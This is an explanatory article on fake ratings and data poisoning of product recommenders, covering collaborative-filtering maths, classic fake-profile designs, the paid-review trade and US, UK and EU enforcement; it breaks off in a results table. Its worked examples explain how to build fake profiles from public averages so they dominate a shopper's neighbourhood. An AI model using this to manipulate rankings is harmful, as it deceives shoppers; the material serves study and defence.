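# How fake ratings manipulate product recommenders, and which data checks can stop them

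## Recommenders, ratings and data poisoning

A recommender, or recommendation engine, is a system that predicts which products each user will want and shows the highest-ranked ones. Large shops need one because no shopper can look through the whole catalogue. Amazon (2025) reports in its risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act that its European range contains hundreds of millions of products. Most recommenders learn from what other shoppers did before, which makes them useful but also gives sellers a way to cheat. Anyone who places an order or leaves a rating adds to the data the system learns from, and a person who supplies enough false data may get a bad product shown to people who would never have looked for it. Researchers called this practice shilling twenty years ago and now treat it as a form of data poisoning.

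### What a recommender takes in

An explicit rating is an opinion that the user states, such as four stars out of five. An implicit rating is one that the system infers from behaviour, such as a click or a purchase. Burke, Mobasher and colleagues (2005) point out in *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* that implicit ratings contain no dislikes. If a visitor spends longer on page B than on page A, she probably prefers B, but the log doesn't show that she disliked A. *Manipulating Recommender Systems*, a survey of attacks and countermeasures by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), groups ratings with written comments as data that users supply actively, while clicks, views and purchases accumulate passively.

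Amazon has published two lists of the data its systems use. The risk assessment names clicks, additions to the cart, purchases, the current search query and product attributes such as availability. An audited description of Amazon's customer profiling (Amazon, 2026) adds wish lists, pages viewed, search history, returns, videos watched and Kindle books read. Neither list names star ratings, although both leave room for them (the second has an open category for information that customers actively provide). A fake purchase may therefore help a manipulator as much as fake praise, or more. It can also matter outside the personalised parts of the shop, because Amazon's "featured" search results take account of how often customers have bought an item.

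### Training and retraining

A profile is the full set of ratings or interactions recorded for one account. Together, the profiles form a table with a row for each user and a column for each product. Nearly all of the cells are empty because each user has tried only a small fraction of the products. Collaborative filtering predicts a user's taste from the ratings and behaviour of other users, which means estimating the empty cells from the filled ones.

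Some collaborative filters do this by comparing profiles directly. Others train a model, and Nguyen and colleagues write the training task as a minimisation:

minimise over θ: the sum of ℓ( f(u, i; θ), r(u, i) ) over all recorded ratings

Here r(u, i) is the rating that user u gave item i, f is the model's prediction for the same pair, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and ℓ is a penalty for error, often the squared difference. If the recorded rating is five stars and the model predicts three, the squared difference is four. Training changes θ until the total penalty is as small as the procedure can make it. Because that total depends on the recorded ratings and not on the product itself, a false five-star rating affects θ exactly as an honest one would.

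Operators retrain recommenders as tastes and catalogues change, and the retraining schedule determines how soon a fake rating can affect recommendations. Retraining from scratch every day would cost Netflix too much, according to *GenPage* (2026), so each day engineers update the previous day's model with the latest data and a sample of older data, and they periodically run a larger pass over a long historical window. The e-commerce model in *TBGRecall* (2025) would need up to five days to train on one day's data, so its developers split users at random into ten groups and train on the last ten days of one group's data at a time. An updated model is ready the next day, but any single account may wait several rounds before its data is used. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a much faster system at ByteDance, which learns from user actions as they arrive and updates the live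 model at intervals of minutes.

Fake ratings can keep affecting a model after it stops training on them, because each update usually starts from the parameters learned in the last one (*DIET*, 2026). *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well retrained models retain past patterns (stability) and adapt to new ones (plasticity). Operators want some of both, but a very stable model would presumably also retain patterns that came from fake ratings.

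### Average, prediction and list

A hypothetical marketplace has one million accounts. One seller offers a poor phone charger, which 200 honest buyers have rated two stars on average. A shopper may see the charger in three different outputs of the site, which are easy to confuse.

The displayed average is the star figure on the product page, which is the same for every shopper. On some sites it is the arithmetic mean. Amazon showed an unweighted average until 2015, when it introduced a machine-learned formula, as GeekWire reported in *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. According to a current Amazon help article, newer reviews and reviews from verified purchasers carry more weight. A star rating from someone without a verified purchase is not counted until that person adds text, an image or a video, according to a help page that SEAmod, an Amazon moderator,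 quoted on the company's seller forum.

A personal prediction is the model's estimate of the rating one shopper would give a product. It might be 1.8 stars for someone who buys expensive electronics and 3.9 for someone who always buys the cheapest cable.

To make the top-20 list, the system sorts the products a shopper has not yet rated by predicted score and keeps the twenty highest. The charger appears only if its score is among those twenty, so even a large rise in its score can leave the list unchanged. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) ask whether it matters that an attack has changed the prediction for the 500th item if a user looks only at the top ten. Burke and colleagues agree that entry into the top of the list is a more practical measure of harm than a change in predicted score.

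Suppose the seller now obtains 500 five-star ratings. A plain average would rise from 2.0 to about 4.1, since (200 × 2 + 500 × 5) / 700 = 4.14. This would mislead anyone who opens the product page, but the average alone doesn't determine whether the recommender sends new shoppers there. That depends on the recommender.

### Poisoning, promotion and the two ratios

NIST, the US standards agency, describes *data poisoning* as an attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data". In a recommender, the manipulator adds or alters training data so that the model trained on it behaves as they want. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish poisoning from attacks that leave the model unchanged and feed it misleading input during use, for instance by tampering with one shopper's browsing history for one session. Poisoning changes what the model learns, so its effects persist and reach many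 shoppers.

A promotion attack is data poisoning meant to get one product, the target item, recommended more often. A demotion attack is meant to get a product, typically a competitor's, recommended less often. Lam and Riedl called these "push" and "nuke" attacks, terms that are still used in the literature. Untargeted attacks aim to make all of a site's recommendations worse. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, expect untargeted attacks to come from rival platforms, and promotion and demotion attacks to come from individual vendors. *Spattack* (2025) describes targeted attacks as usually stealthier and more harmful than untargeted ones, because a slight bias towards one product may go unnoticed where a general decline would not.

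The charger's seller wants promotion, and the means are 500 fake profiles. A fake profile is one that somebody creates or pays for in order to change what the recommender shows; a real person may well sit behind it. Two ratios describe such an attack, and Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, define both. The first measures its size:

poisoning ratio = fake profiles / users = 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.05%

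(Whether the million already includes the 500 makes no practical difference.) The second measures its success:

HR@20 = real users whose top 20 includes the target item / real users evaluated

HR stands for hit ratio. Over a million real shoppers, an HR@20 of 1% would put the charger in 10,000 lists. An item may have a hit ratio above zero without any attack, so only the change from before the attack to after it shows the effect of the manipulation. HR@20 counts first place and twentieth place the same, which is why Mao and colleagues also report measures that depend on rank. It also doesn't measure sales, since a hit only means that the item appeared on a shopper's list.

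The charger example deliberately uses few fake accounts, equal to 0.05% of the marketplace's users. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier attacks typically needed fake data from more than 1% of a platform's users before recommendations changed noticeably. In this marketplace, 1% would be 10,000 accounts, twenty times as many as the seller has. Sceptics have used the 1% figure to argue that poisoning a large platform is impractical, but their argument is much weaker if 0.05% can be enough.

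Academic study of the problem began in the early 2000s. In *Promoting Recommendations* (2002), O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre tested several attack strategies and complained that researchers compared collaborative filters on accuracy but ignored robustness, the ability to predict well from noisy data. Lam and Riedl followed in 2004 with experiments on film ratings. For the next decade or so, most attacks used rules that a person could write by hand. Each fake profile gave the target the top rating and filled in the rest with random ratings, ratings near each item's average, or ratings of popular products. Wang and colleagues note that such rules leave fixed patterns, and defenders learned to spot them. Researchers then began to compute the fake ratings, as a 2016 NeurIPS paper did for models that factorise the ratings table. The general form is now a two-level optimisation that alternates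 between an inner step, which trains the model on real and fake data together, and an outer step, which adjusts the fake data to serve the attacker's goal. Later work added neural networks that learn to imitate real users. The latest work in autumn 2026 was *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), which uses AI agents, and *AlignPoison* (2026), which attacks recommenders that generate suggestions much as a language model generates text.

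### The path of a rating

Between the seller's decision and a stranger's order, a false rating passes through six stages.

1. Submission. Someone logs into one of the 500 accounts and buys the charger, clicks on it, awards it five stars or writes a review.
2. Storage. The marketplace records the action. In ByteDance's system one queue logs what users do, another carries the facts about user and item, and a program joins the two into training examples. It must keep some of those facts for days, because a shopper may buy long after first seeing a product.
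3. Training. The next update fits the model to the stored examples, false ones included.
4. Ranking. The updated model scores the charger for each real shopper, and for some of them the score is now high enough for the top 20.
5. Purchase. Some of the people who see the charger buy it.
6. New data. Their orders and ratings go into storage, and the cycle starts again from honest accounts.

The last stage can make an attack partly self-sustaining. A deceived shopper places a real order, which a model that learns from purchases will count in the charger's favour. The charger is poor, so ratings from these buyers should counteract this, but buyers may rate it higher than it deserves. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their ratings towards the prediction the system showed them, even when it was inaccurate. Returns probably correct the problem better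 where the recommender uses them, and Amazon includes returns history among its inputs.

### What the manipulator can and cannot do

The charger's seller uses the 500 accounts to do what any customer can do, which is browse, order, rate and review. The seller does not break into the database, alter the model directly or take over anybody else's account. Lam and Riedl set the same limit in 2004, when they allowed their attacker only to add new users and ratings and left out system hacking, password cracking and bribery.

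This rules out two related kinds of attack. In profile pollution, the attacker exploits a web security flaw to insert actions into genuine users' histories. In model poisoning, the attacker sends corrupted updates from a user device that does part of the training, as in federated systems. A seller who can only act as a customer of a shop that trains its model centrally can't carry out either attack.

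An attacker who can only add ratings also has less power than one who can edit them. Burke and colleagues observe that an attacker writes all of a fake user's profile but can only add to an item's record. The attacker can't change or remove the 200 honest buyers' ratings of the charger.

How much an attacker knows is harder to establish, and published attacks make very different assumptions about it. Mao and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who knows neither the algorithm nor its parameters and has only part of the training data. Access to part of the data is realistic, because samples of Amazon and Steam data are public. *Spattack* criticizes several well-known attacks for assuming access to the complete interaction history, which no ordinary seller has. Their results are best read as an upper limit on what a seller could achieve. A seller who knows less may do nearly as well, though,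 since O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could still succeed when the attacker knew little about the ratings.

The remaining limit is the number of accounts an attacker can get. Many sites restrict how many a person can register from one device or address, and running a large number takes money and labour, so Mao and colleagues cap their attacker at 0.1% of users. They warn that even an attack with a low poisoning ratio must still get past other obstacles, such as bot detection and fraud checks. They also note that they measured how fake data affects the model and did not test a complete attack on a defended site. The charger seller still needs 500 accounts that the marketplace accepts as customers, and would usually have to pay for them.

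## The trade in fake ratings

The charger's seller can get 500 fake ratings in several ways, which differ in who gets paid and in what the marketplace's records show afterwards. A fake rating is much harder to tell from an honest one when there is a real order behind it.

### Where false ratings come from

The best-documented method is to refund real customers. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer buys the product on Amazon and leaves a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. Most sellers also cover the PayPal fee and the sales tax. For roughly 15% of products they add a commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15, so the reviewer's main reward is the free product.

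Suppose the charger sells for $20 and costs $6 to make and deliver, and the marketplace keeps 15% of the price (all three figures are invented). For each paid review, the seller receives $17 from the marketplace, refunds the buyer $20 and spends $6 on the charger, losing $9. Five hundred reviews cost the seller $4,500, or $7,620 if every buyer also gets the average commission. The marketplace earns $1,500 in fees on the same orders.

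Because the buyer really orders the product, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase" and gives it the extra weight that reviews from verified purchasers get. Sellers in the Facebook groups also wanted people who had reviewed before, so all the other ratings in a paid reviewer's profile may be honest. The buyer searches for the product, clicks on it and orders it, so the recommender receives several false signals of interest along with the five-star rating.

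Other sellers go to a broker. *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes websites that specialise in fake reviews and coordinate individuals or bots to post them. The seller pays the website, which pays its reviewers or runs the accounts itself. An account that only posts a rating leaves no purchase record. In the view of He et al., Amazon is more likely to filter out reviews from bots and cheap hired writers than reviews from refunded customers.

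Some sellers and brokers create sham orders, a practice often called brushing. They place an order in someone else's name and ship an empty or nearly worthless parcel. The marketplace then has a real record of payment and delivery for something nobody chose to buy. A recommender that learns from purchases will count the order even if no review follows.

Language models can write the text of a fake review, but posting it still takes an account, and the text has no effect on a recommender that learns only from star ratings and orders. It is more useful when the recommender uses review text, or when a site ignores an unverified star rating until the user adds text, as Amazon does. It is uncertain how many reviews come from language models, because any count depends on software that guesses from the style who wrote a text. Machine-written reviews and fake reviews also overlap only in part, since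 some honest buyers use a model to tidy their wording.

| Method | Who gets paid | Genuine purchase record? |
|---|---|---|
| Refunded buyer | The buyer, in goods and sometimes cash; the marketplace, in fees | Yes |
| Accounts run in bulk | The broker or website that controls them | Only if the accounts place orders |
| Sham order | The broker, the parcel carrier and the marketplace | Yes, for goods nobody chose |
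| Employees posing as customers | Staff, through their wages | Only if they also buy |
| Text from a language model | The software provider | None of its own |

### What happened to products that bought reviews

Every week from October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants working for He and colleagues scrolled through the Facebook groups and picked products more or less at random, ignoring the category and the number of comments. The posts gave a photograph and search words instead of a link, and the assistants used these to find about 1,500 products on Amazon. The team took the dates of a seller's first and last posts as the rough start and end of the campaign. They then tracked each product's reviews, price, advertising and sales rank, which is Amazon's ordering of products by recent sales. For comparison, they also tracked 2,714 competing products that appeared on the same search pages.

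Between March and October 2020, the team found about 23 groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests. That makes some 13,000 requests a day, although sellers may have posted the same product in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but new ones soon replaced them. The products spanned many categories, most commonly beauty, health and home goods. Nearly all came from third-party sellers, and almost none were from well-known brands.

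Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less. While they ran, the average rating in a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, then began to fall after about two weeks. The number of new weekly reviews nearly doubled. Estimated sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results.

These before-and-after comparisons mix several causes. Some of the extra sales were the paid reviewers' own orders, and sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising in the same weeks. Better evidence of cause comes from a short period in which Amazon sharply changed how it deleted reviews. He and colleagues used that change to separate the effect of the reviews from everything else the sellers were doing, and found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

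Sales peaked in the week of the last Facebook post and then declined. Ratings started to fall within a week or two and ended up clearly lower than before the campaign. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. But the products kept their higher position in search results for at least two months.

Amazon found many of the fakes, eventually deleting about 43% of the reviews on products that had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on other products. But the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and by then most campaigns had finished. Deleted and surviving reviews were about equally likely to come from verified purchases, as one would expect if paid reviewers buy the product.

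### Do good or bad products buy reviews?

Economists had reasons to think that sellers of good products might buy more fake reviews. In a model by Dellarocas, cited by He and colleagues, high-quality sellers buy most of the fake reviews if each increase in rating raises sales by more than the last. The fake reviews would then make ratings more informative. Economists make a similar argument about advertising: a firm with a good product gains more from a first sale, because satisfied customers come back or tell others. Sellers of new products with no reviews also have a reason to buy a few, since shoppers hesitate to be the first to try a product.

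The products' ratings at the start of a campaign seem to fit this view. They averaged 4.4 stars, and only 14% of the products were below four stars, compared with 19.5% of competitors. However, earlier campaigns that the researchers missed could have inflated those ratings. Either way, the data give little support to the idea that sellers mainly use fake reviews to launch new products. Only 94 of the 1,500 products recruited reviewers in their first month on Amazon, and only about 8% had no reviews when the researchers first saw them recruiting.

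The main evidence for the opposite view is how ratings change after a campaign. Some change is expected whatever the product's quality, because the share of one-star reviews rises when paid five-star reviews stop. But that alone doesn't explain why ratings fell below their starting level. If an earlier campaign had inflated the starting level, the comparison is less reliable, but the product had then been overrated all along.

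Alternatively, buyers may punish an overrated product by giving it one star when they would otherwise have given it three. He and his colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that shoppers lose either way, because they paid too much or passed over a better alternative. This is a good argument that fake ratings harm shoppers, but a weaker one that the products are low quality, since an average product could attract the same angry reviews.

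The youngest products provide the most convincing evidence. Among those listed for under 60 days, the share of one-star ratings had risen to more than 20% two months after recruitment stopped, a much sharper rise than for older products. If these had been good products that only needed help getting noticed, the pattern should have been the reverse. On balance, the study supports the conclusion that products in these groups were mostly worse than their ratings suggested, but not that most were terrible. A product with 200 ratings and a two-star average would have been unusual in this sample. The sample also covers only sellers who recruited in groups that anyone could find. Established brands may buy reviews through more private channels or not at all.

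### Why the trade persists

Osborne's report, published in October 2026, describes much the same business six years later. Sellers still use Facebook to offer free products or commissions for five-star ratings. The report also covers Google Maps, where Canadian professional practices have reportedly paid for reviews. Osborne argues that platforms forbid fake reviews but enforce the ban poorly, and asks whether they profit from letting the trade continue. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up, as part of a wider investigation of the company, but has made no finding against it.

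Amazon has a short-term interest in tolerating fake reviews, because it collects its fee on a paid reviewer's order as on any other. In the long term it has an interest in stopping them, because shoppers who no longer trust ratings may stop buying. He and colleagues did not settle which interest explains Amazon's behaviour.

Osborne has little confidence in teaching consumers to spot fakes. The report instead proposes that platforms ban or suspend offenders, warn shoppers, lower the search positions of the products involved, and try other review systems that give sellers less reason to cheat. It would also require social networks to vet advertisers and block the search terms that lead to review groups. Sherry He and colleagues had also favoured lowering search positions. They observed no such penalty on Amazon, and thought that one could turn fake reviews from a profitable business into a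 highly unprofitable one.

### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had a rule on consumer reviews since October 21, 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for letters to suspected offenders, includes the rule's full text. Under the rule, a star rating counts as a consumer review even if it has no words. The rule bars businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what happened when they did. It also bars businesses from buying such reviews of their own products if they knew or should have known that the reviews were false.

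Another section forbids paying for reviews on condition that they express a particular sentiment. It matters most for refunded buyers because, according to the FTC's staff guidance, the ban on false reviews covers the reviewer's experience, not their opinion. A refunded buyer who tried the charger and falsely claims to like it has misstated only an opinion. The seller has still broken the rule by demanding five stars in return for the refund, even if the review discloses the payment.

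Ordinary consumers cannot be liable under the rule, even if they take money for a five-star review, but brokers can. A court may fine a business up to $53,088 per violation. If it counted each of the charger's 500 ratings as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $26.5 million, thousands of times what the ratings cost.

The marketplace faces much less legal risk under the rule. It isn't liable for fake reviews that it merely hosts, even if it averages the star ratings. According to the staff guidance, the rule doesn't require it to investigate whether reviews are fake. Its main risk comes from the section on suppression, which bars a business from presenting the reviews it displays as most or all of those submitted if it has withheld some because they were negative. It may withhold reviews that it reasonably believes are fake, or use other criteria that it applies equally to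 positive and negative reviews.

### Enforcement since 2024

The FTC was slow to start enforcing the rule. DLA Piper (2025) reported that by December 2025 the agency had alleged a breach in only one case, against a company called Growth Cave. The company had used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. That month the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name.

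The first big case about fabricated reviews followed in April 2026. The FTC alleged that employees of TruHeight, which sold supplements meant to make children taller, had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website. TruHeight had also offered free or discounted products for five-star reviews on its site and other platforms, a method similar to the charger seller's. The FTC has since finalized a settlement order.

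In May 2026 the Department of Justice sued Premium Home Service over more than 15,000 fake business listings on Google Search and Maps. The listings advertised local plumbers and electricians who did not exist. According to the FTC, which had investigated the case with the Illinois attorney general, the company also posted fake five-star reviews to dilute real one-star reviews and raise the overall ratings.

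The FTC has set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it accused in 2024 of letting subscribers generate false reviews, LexBlog reports. The order had banned the company from offering any service that generates them. The Commission concluded that the complaint did not meet the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A seller who posts generated reviews still breaks the 2024 rule, which applies however the seller produced the text.

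Private lawsuits add some pressure. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC rule, but the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) notes class actions under state law in Florida, California and Illinois over some of the same practices.

### SHEIN and the missing bad reviews

In the largest recent case, the FTC sued three companies in the SHEIN fashion group on November 24, 2026 for allegedly holding back honest criticism, and filed a proposed $100 million settlement. In *Did you order from Shein?*, Richards (2026) reports that the agency alleges SHEIN's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. SHEIN also allegedly suppressed reviews from customers who had returned their purchases, a group likely to include many of the least satisfied.

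The proposed order would forbid both practices. A federal judge still had to sign it when *Shopped at Shein?* (Hooke, 2026) reported on the case on December 3. SHEIN neither admits nor denies the allegations, and a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company disagrees with parts of the FTC's account (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The complaint also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and claims about suppliers and cotton, so the $100 million is not a penalty for hiding reviews alone. A lawyer Hooke consulted thought the complaint focused on late and missing orders. Fashion Nova paid $4.2 million to settle an earlier FTC case specifically about blocked negative reviews.

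Suppressing honest ratings can distort an average as much as adding fake praise does. Suppose the charger's 200 honest ratings consist of 100 one-star, 40 two-star, 30 three-star, 20 four-star and 10 five-star ratings, which gives the average of 2.0. If the marketplace blocked every rating below four stars, the remaining 30 would average 4.33, higher than the 4.14 the seller reached by adding 500 fakes. The recommender could also be distorted if it were trained only on published reviews rather than on every submitted rating, because its data would lack the blocked complaints.

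### British and European rules

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further than the American rule. Since April 2025 it has banned traders from submitting or commissioning fake reviews or reviews that conceal an incentive. A seller who secretly refunds buyers for reviews therefore breaks the law even without asking for five stars. Anyone who publishes reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones, a duty that American hosts don't have. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. In 2025, Google and Amazon each gave the authority undertakings to do more against fake reviews, Google before the ban took effect and Amazon after.

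EU law falls between the two. The version of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that has applied since May 2022 bans traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews to promote products. A shop that says its reviews come from real buyers must take reasonable steps to check that they do, and must tell shoppers whether and how it ensures this. A purchase check would not catch the charger's refunded buyers, since they did buy it.

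### Reviews, rankings and recommendations

These laws mostly concern what a shopper reads. The American definition of a consumer review covers only evaluations that appear on a site for displaying them. It excludes sham orders and false clicks, which are not evaluations, and private ratings that only the recommender uses, which are not displayed. The rule has a section on fake likes, views and saves, but it treats them as signs of someone's influence on social media. The FTC would have to use its general power against deceptive practices, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, to pursue a seller who used only sham orders.

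Ranking has come up in enforcement as part of a fraud case. FTC commissioner Meador said that Premium Home Service's owners "gamed search engine results" with invented businesses and reviews, but the deception customers encountered was the fake firms and their fake praise. The staff guidance discusses the order in which a site shows reviews. Putting all the five-star reviews first doesn't count as suppression under the rule, although making the negative ones hard to find could violate Section 5. The rule has no provision on the order in which a site shows products.

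The British Act comes closer, because its duties cover both reviews and "consumer review information", meaning information derived from or influenced by reviews. A star average clearly qualifies. Read literally, the phrase could also include a list of products recommended by a model trained on ratings. The marketplace would then have to take reasonable steps to keep fake ratings from making that list misleading. That would be a bold reading, and it would not cover a recommender trained only on orders and clicks.

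The EU addresses recommenders directly in the Digital Services Act, the law under which Amazon publishes its risk assessments. The largest platforms must assess serious risks to their users' rights, including consumer protection. The assessment must consider the design of their recommenders and intentional manipulation of the service, for example through inauthentic use. Platforms must then take reasonable measures against the risks they find. Using five hundred accounts to order and praise a bad charger is plainly inauthentic use, even without written reviews. But the duty concerns systemic risks and falls on the platform, so a single seller's campaign would matter mainly as an example of a wider weakness.

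## How fake profiles change a nearest-neighbour recommender

Early collaborative filters predicted what a person would think of an item by finding people with similar ratings and averaging their opinions, without training a model. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues described this method in 1994 in *GroupLens*, a system that predicted which Usenet news articles a reader would like. They assumed that people who had agreed in the past would probably agree again. Large shops now mostly use trained models, but the older method shows most clearly how a fake profile works because a reader can check every step by hand.

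### Comparing users

To predict how user u would rate product i, the user-based version takes three steps.

1. It measures how similar u is to each other user v who has rated product i.
2. It keeps the k most similar of these users, called the neighbours.
3. It averages the neighbours' ratings of product i, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which the algorithm computes over the products j that both users have rated:

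s(u, v) = Σ (r(u, j) − m(u)) (r(v, j) − m(v)) / √( Σ (r(u, j) − m(u))² × Σ (r(v, j) − m(v))² )

Here r(u, j) is u's rating of product j, and m(u) is u's average over the shared products. The result is 1 if the two users' ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. The prediction is then a weighted average over the k neighbours:

prediction(u, i) = Σ s(u, v) × r(v, i) / Σ s(u, v)

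Suppose Ana has rated products A, B and C, and the recommender has to predict her rating of the charger. Suppose also that only three honest buyers, Ben, Cal and Dee, have rated the charger.

| User | A | B | C | Charger | Similarity to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.971 |
| Cal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.971 |
| Dee | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.891 |
| Two fake profiles, each | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.996 |

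Ana's average is 3.33, so her ratings differ from it by 1.67, 0.67 and −2.33. Ben's differ from his average of 3.67 by 1.33, 1.33 and −2.67. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 9.33, and dividing that by √(8.67 × 10.67) gives a similarity of 0.971 between Ana and Ben. Cal is equally similar to Ana because his differences from his own average are each half of Ben's.

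With k = 3 and no fake profiles, all three honest buyers are neighbours:

(0.971 × 2 + 0.971 × 2 + 0.891 × 1) / (0.971 + 0.971 + 0.891) = 1.69

The recommender correctly expects Ana to dislike the charger. When the seller adds the two fake profiles, they become her nearest neighbours, and one place is left for Ben or Cal, who tie for it and both gave the charger two stars:

(0.996 × 5 + 0.996 × 5 + 0.971 × 2) / (0.996 + 0.996 + 0.971) = 4.02

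### Why the prediction moves further than the average

The two fake ratings raise the charger's displayed average from 1.67 to 3.0, but they raise Ana's prediction from 1.69 to 4.02. The prediction rises more mainly because it uses only Ana's three nearest neighbours. The fakes are two of the five ratings in the average, but they take two of the three places in her neighbourhood and push out two honest buyers, whose ratings no longer count towards her prediction. The fake profiles' extra similarity to Ana explains very little of the gap. If k were 5, so that all five raters counted, the prediction would be 3.05, almost the same as the displayed average.

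Practical systems often correct for generous and harsh raters. The version that Lam and Riedl tested takes the difference between each neighbour's rating of the product and that neighbour's average rating, then adds the average of these differences to the user's own average. With this correction, Ana's prediction would rise from 2.0 to 3.6 or 3.7, depending on whether Ben or Cal takes the last place among her neighbours. The fakes have less effect because their ratings average four stars, so a five-star rating is only one star above their average. The prediction still changes more than the displayed average does.

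The fake profile's ratings of 5, 4 and 2 are the honest users' average ratings of A, B and C, rounded to whole stars. Averaging cancels out personal quirks, and the resulting profile is closer to Ana's than any other real user's is. A seller can therefore build such a profile from the star averages on product pages, without studying Ana or using any private data.

The full-sized marketplace's million accounts give the charger little protection, because only people who have rated the charger can be neighbours when the system predicts a rating for it. Those raters are 200 honest buyers and 500 fakes, so the fakes make up 71% of the charger's raters but only 0.05% of all users.

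Fake profiles must still resemble the shopper, and in a big catalogue two accounts may share no products. Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues pointed out in *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (2001) that even active customers of a large shop may have bought well under 1% of its products. Many systems also discount a similarity that rests on few shared products. One common rule multiplies the similarity by n/50 when two users share n products and n is below 50, which would cut Ana's similarity to Ben from 0.97 to 0.06. A fake profile with only a few ratings has little influence in such a system.

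### Comparing products

Sarwar and colleagues proposed comparing products instead of users, mainly for speed. Their item-based version finds products whose ratings resemble the charger's, then averages Ana's own ratings of those products, again weighted by similarity. Relationships between products change slowly, so a shop can compute them in advance instead of searching millions of users while a customer waits. Amazon also built its early recommendations on comparisons between products. Smith and Linden write in a 2017 article, quoted by the IEEE Computer Society, that the original algorithm has since spread over most of the web.

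The algorithm usually compares two products using adjusted cosine similarity, which subtracts each user's average from that user's ratings, then checks whether the same people rated both products above or below their averages. Before the attack, the charger has a positive similarity only to product C (0.84), because Ben, Cal and Dee all rated both below their own averages. The algorithm ignores A and B because their similarities to the charger are negative. Ana gave C one star, so her predicted rating for the charger is 1.0.

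The two fake profiles lower the charger's similarity to C from 0.84 to 0.11, but don't make it similar to A or B. C is still the only similar product, so Ana's prediction stays at exactly 1.0, although the same fakes moved the user-based prediction by more than two stars. The fakes match Ana well as users, but the three honest buyers' ratings remain in the charger's column, where no similarity cutoff can remove them.

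### The classic profile designs

A fake profile in a promotion attack gives the target item the top rating. The classic designs differ in how the profiles rate other items, and therefore in what the manipulator has to know.

| Design | Ratings of other products | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random values around the average of all ratings on the site | That one average |
| Average | Values around each product's own average | An average for every product rated |
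| Bandwagon | Top marks for a few very popular products, random values for others | Which products are popular |
| Segment | Top marks for products that one group of customers likes, lowest marks for others | What that group likes |

A random profile resembles any particular shopper only by luck. The average design works much better against user-based systems, for the reason shown in Ana's example. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) reports that this design can work just as well with averages for only a small subset of products, so it requires less knowledge than it seems to.

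The bandwagon design needs even less information, because anyone can find out which products are best-sellers. These few products receive a large share of all ratings, so a fake profile that includes them overlaps with many real ones. *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* (Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues, 2006) cites earlier work for the view that the design is nearly as effective as the average attack, though not against item-based systems.

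Researchers disagree about how much an attacker must know about users' preferences to use the segment design. The 2024 survey *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* calls the necessary knowledge "extensive". Mobasher and colleagues call it very limited, and their experiment supports this, since they chose the products from public lists of popular horror films.

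The perfect-knowledge attack is at the other extreme, with fake profiles that match real ones in everything except the target item. Burke and colleagues doubt that a real attacker could do this. The attack is useful mainly as an upper limit on what the other designs can achieve.

### Lam and Riedl's experiments

Lam and Riedl ran the best-known early test of these attacks in 2004. They added fake profiles to a copy of the data from MovieLens, a film recommender run by their research group. The original data contained 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. They ran 24 experiments, one for every combination of two algorithms (user-based and item-based), two profile designs (random and average), two aims (promotion and demotion) and three attack sizes (25, 50 and 100 fake profiles). Both algorithms used 20 neighbours. The 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each.

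Lam and Riedl measured the average change in the target films' predicted ratings, the number of target films in each user's top 40, and the mean absolute error. Operators commonly use mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings across a test set, to check a recommender's accuracy. Lam and Riedl chose the top 40 because half of MovieLens users' searches for recommendations ended within the first 40 films. The table gives the results of promotion attacks with 100 fake profiles.

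| Algorithm | Design | Rise in predicted rating (stars) | Rise in top-40 appearances | Rise in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 1,918% | 0.019 |
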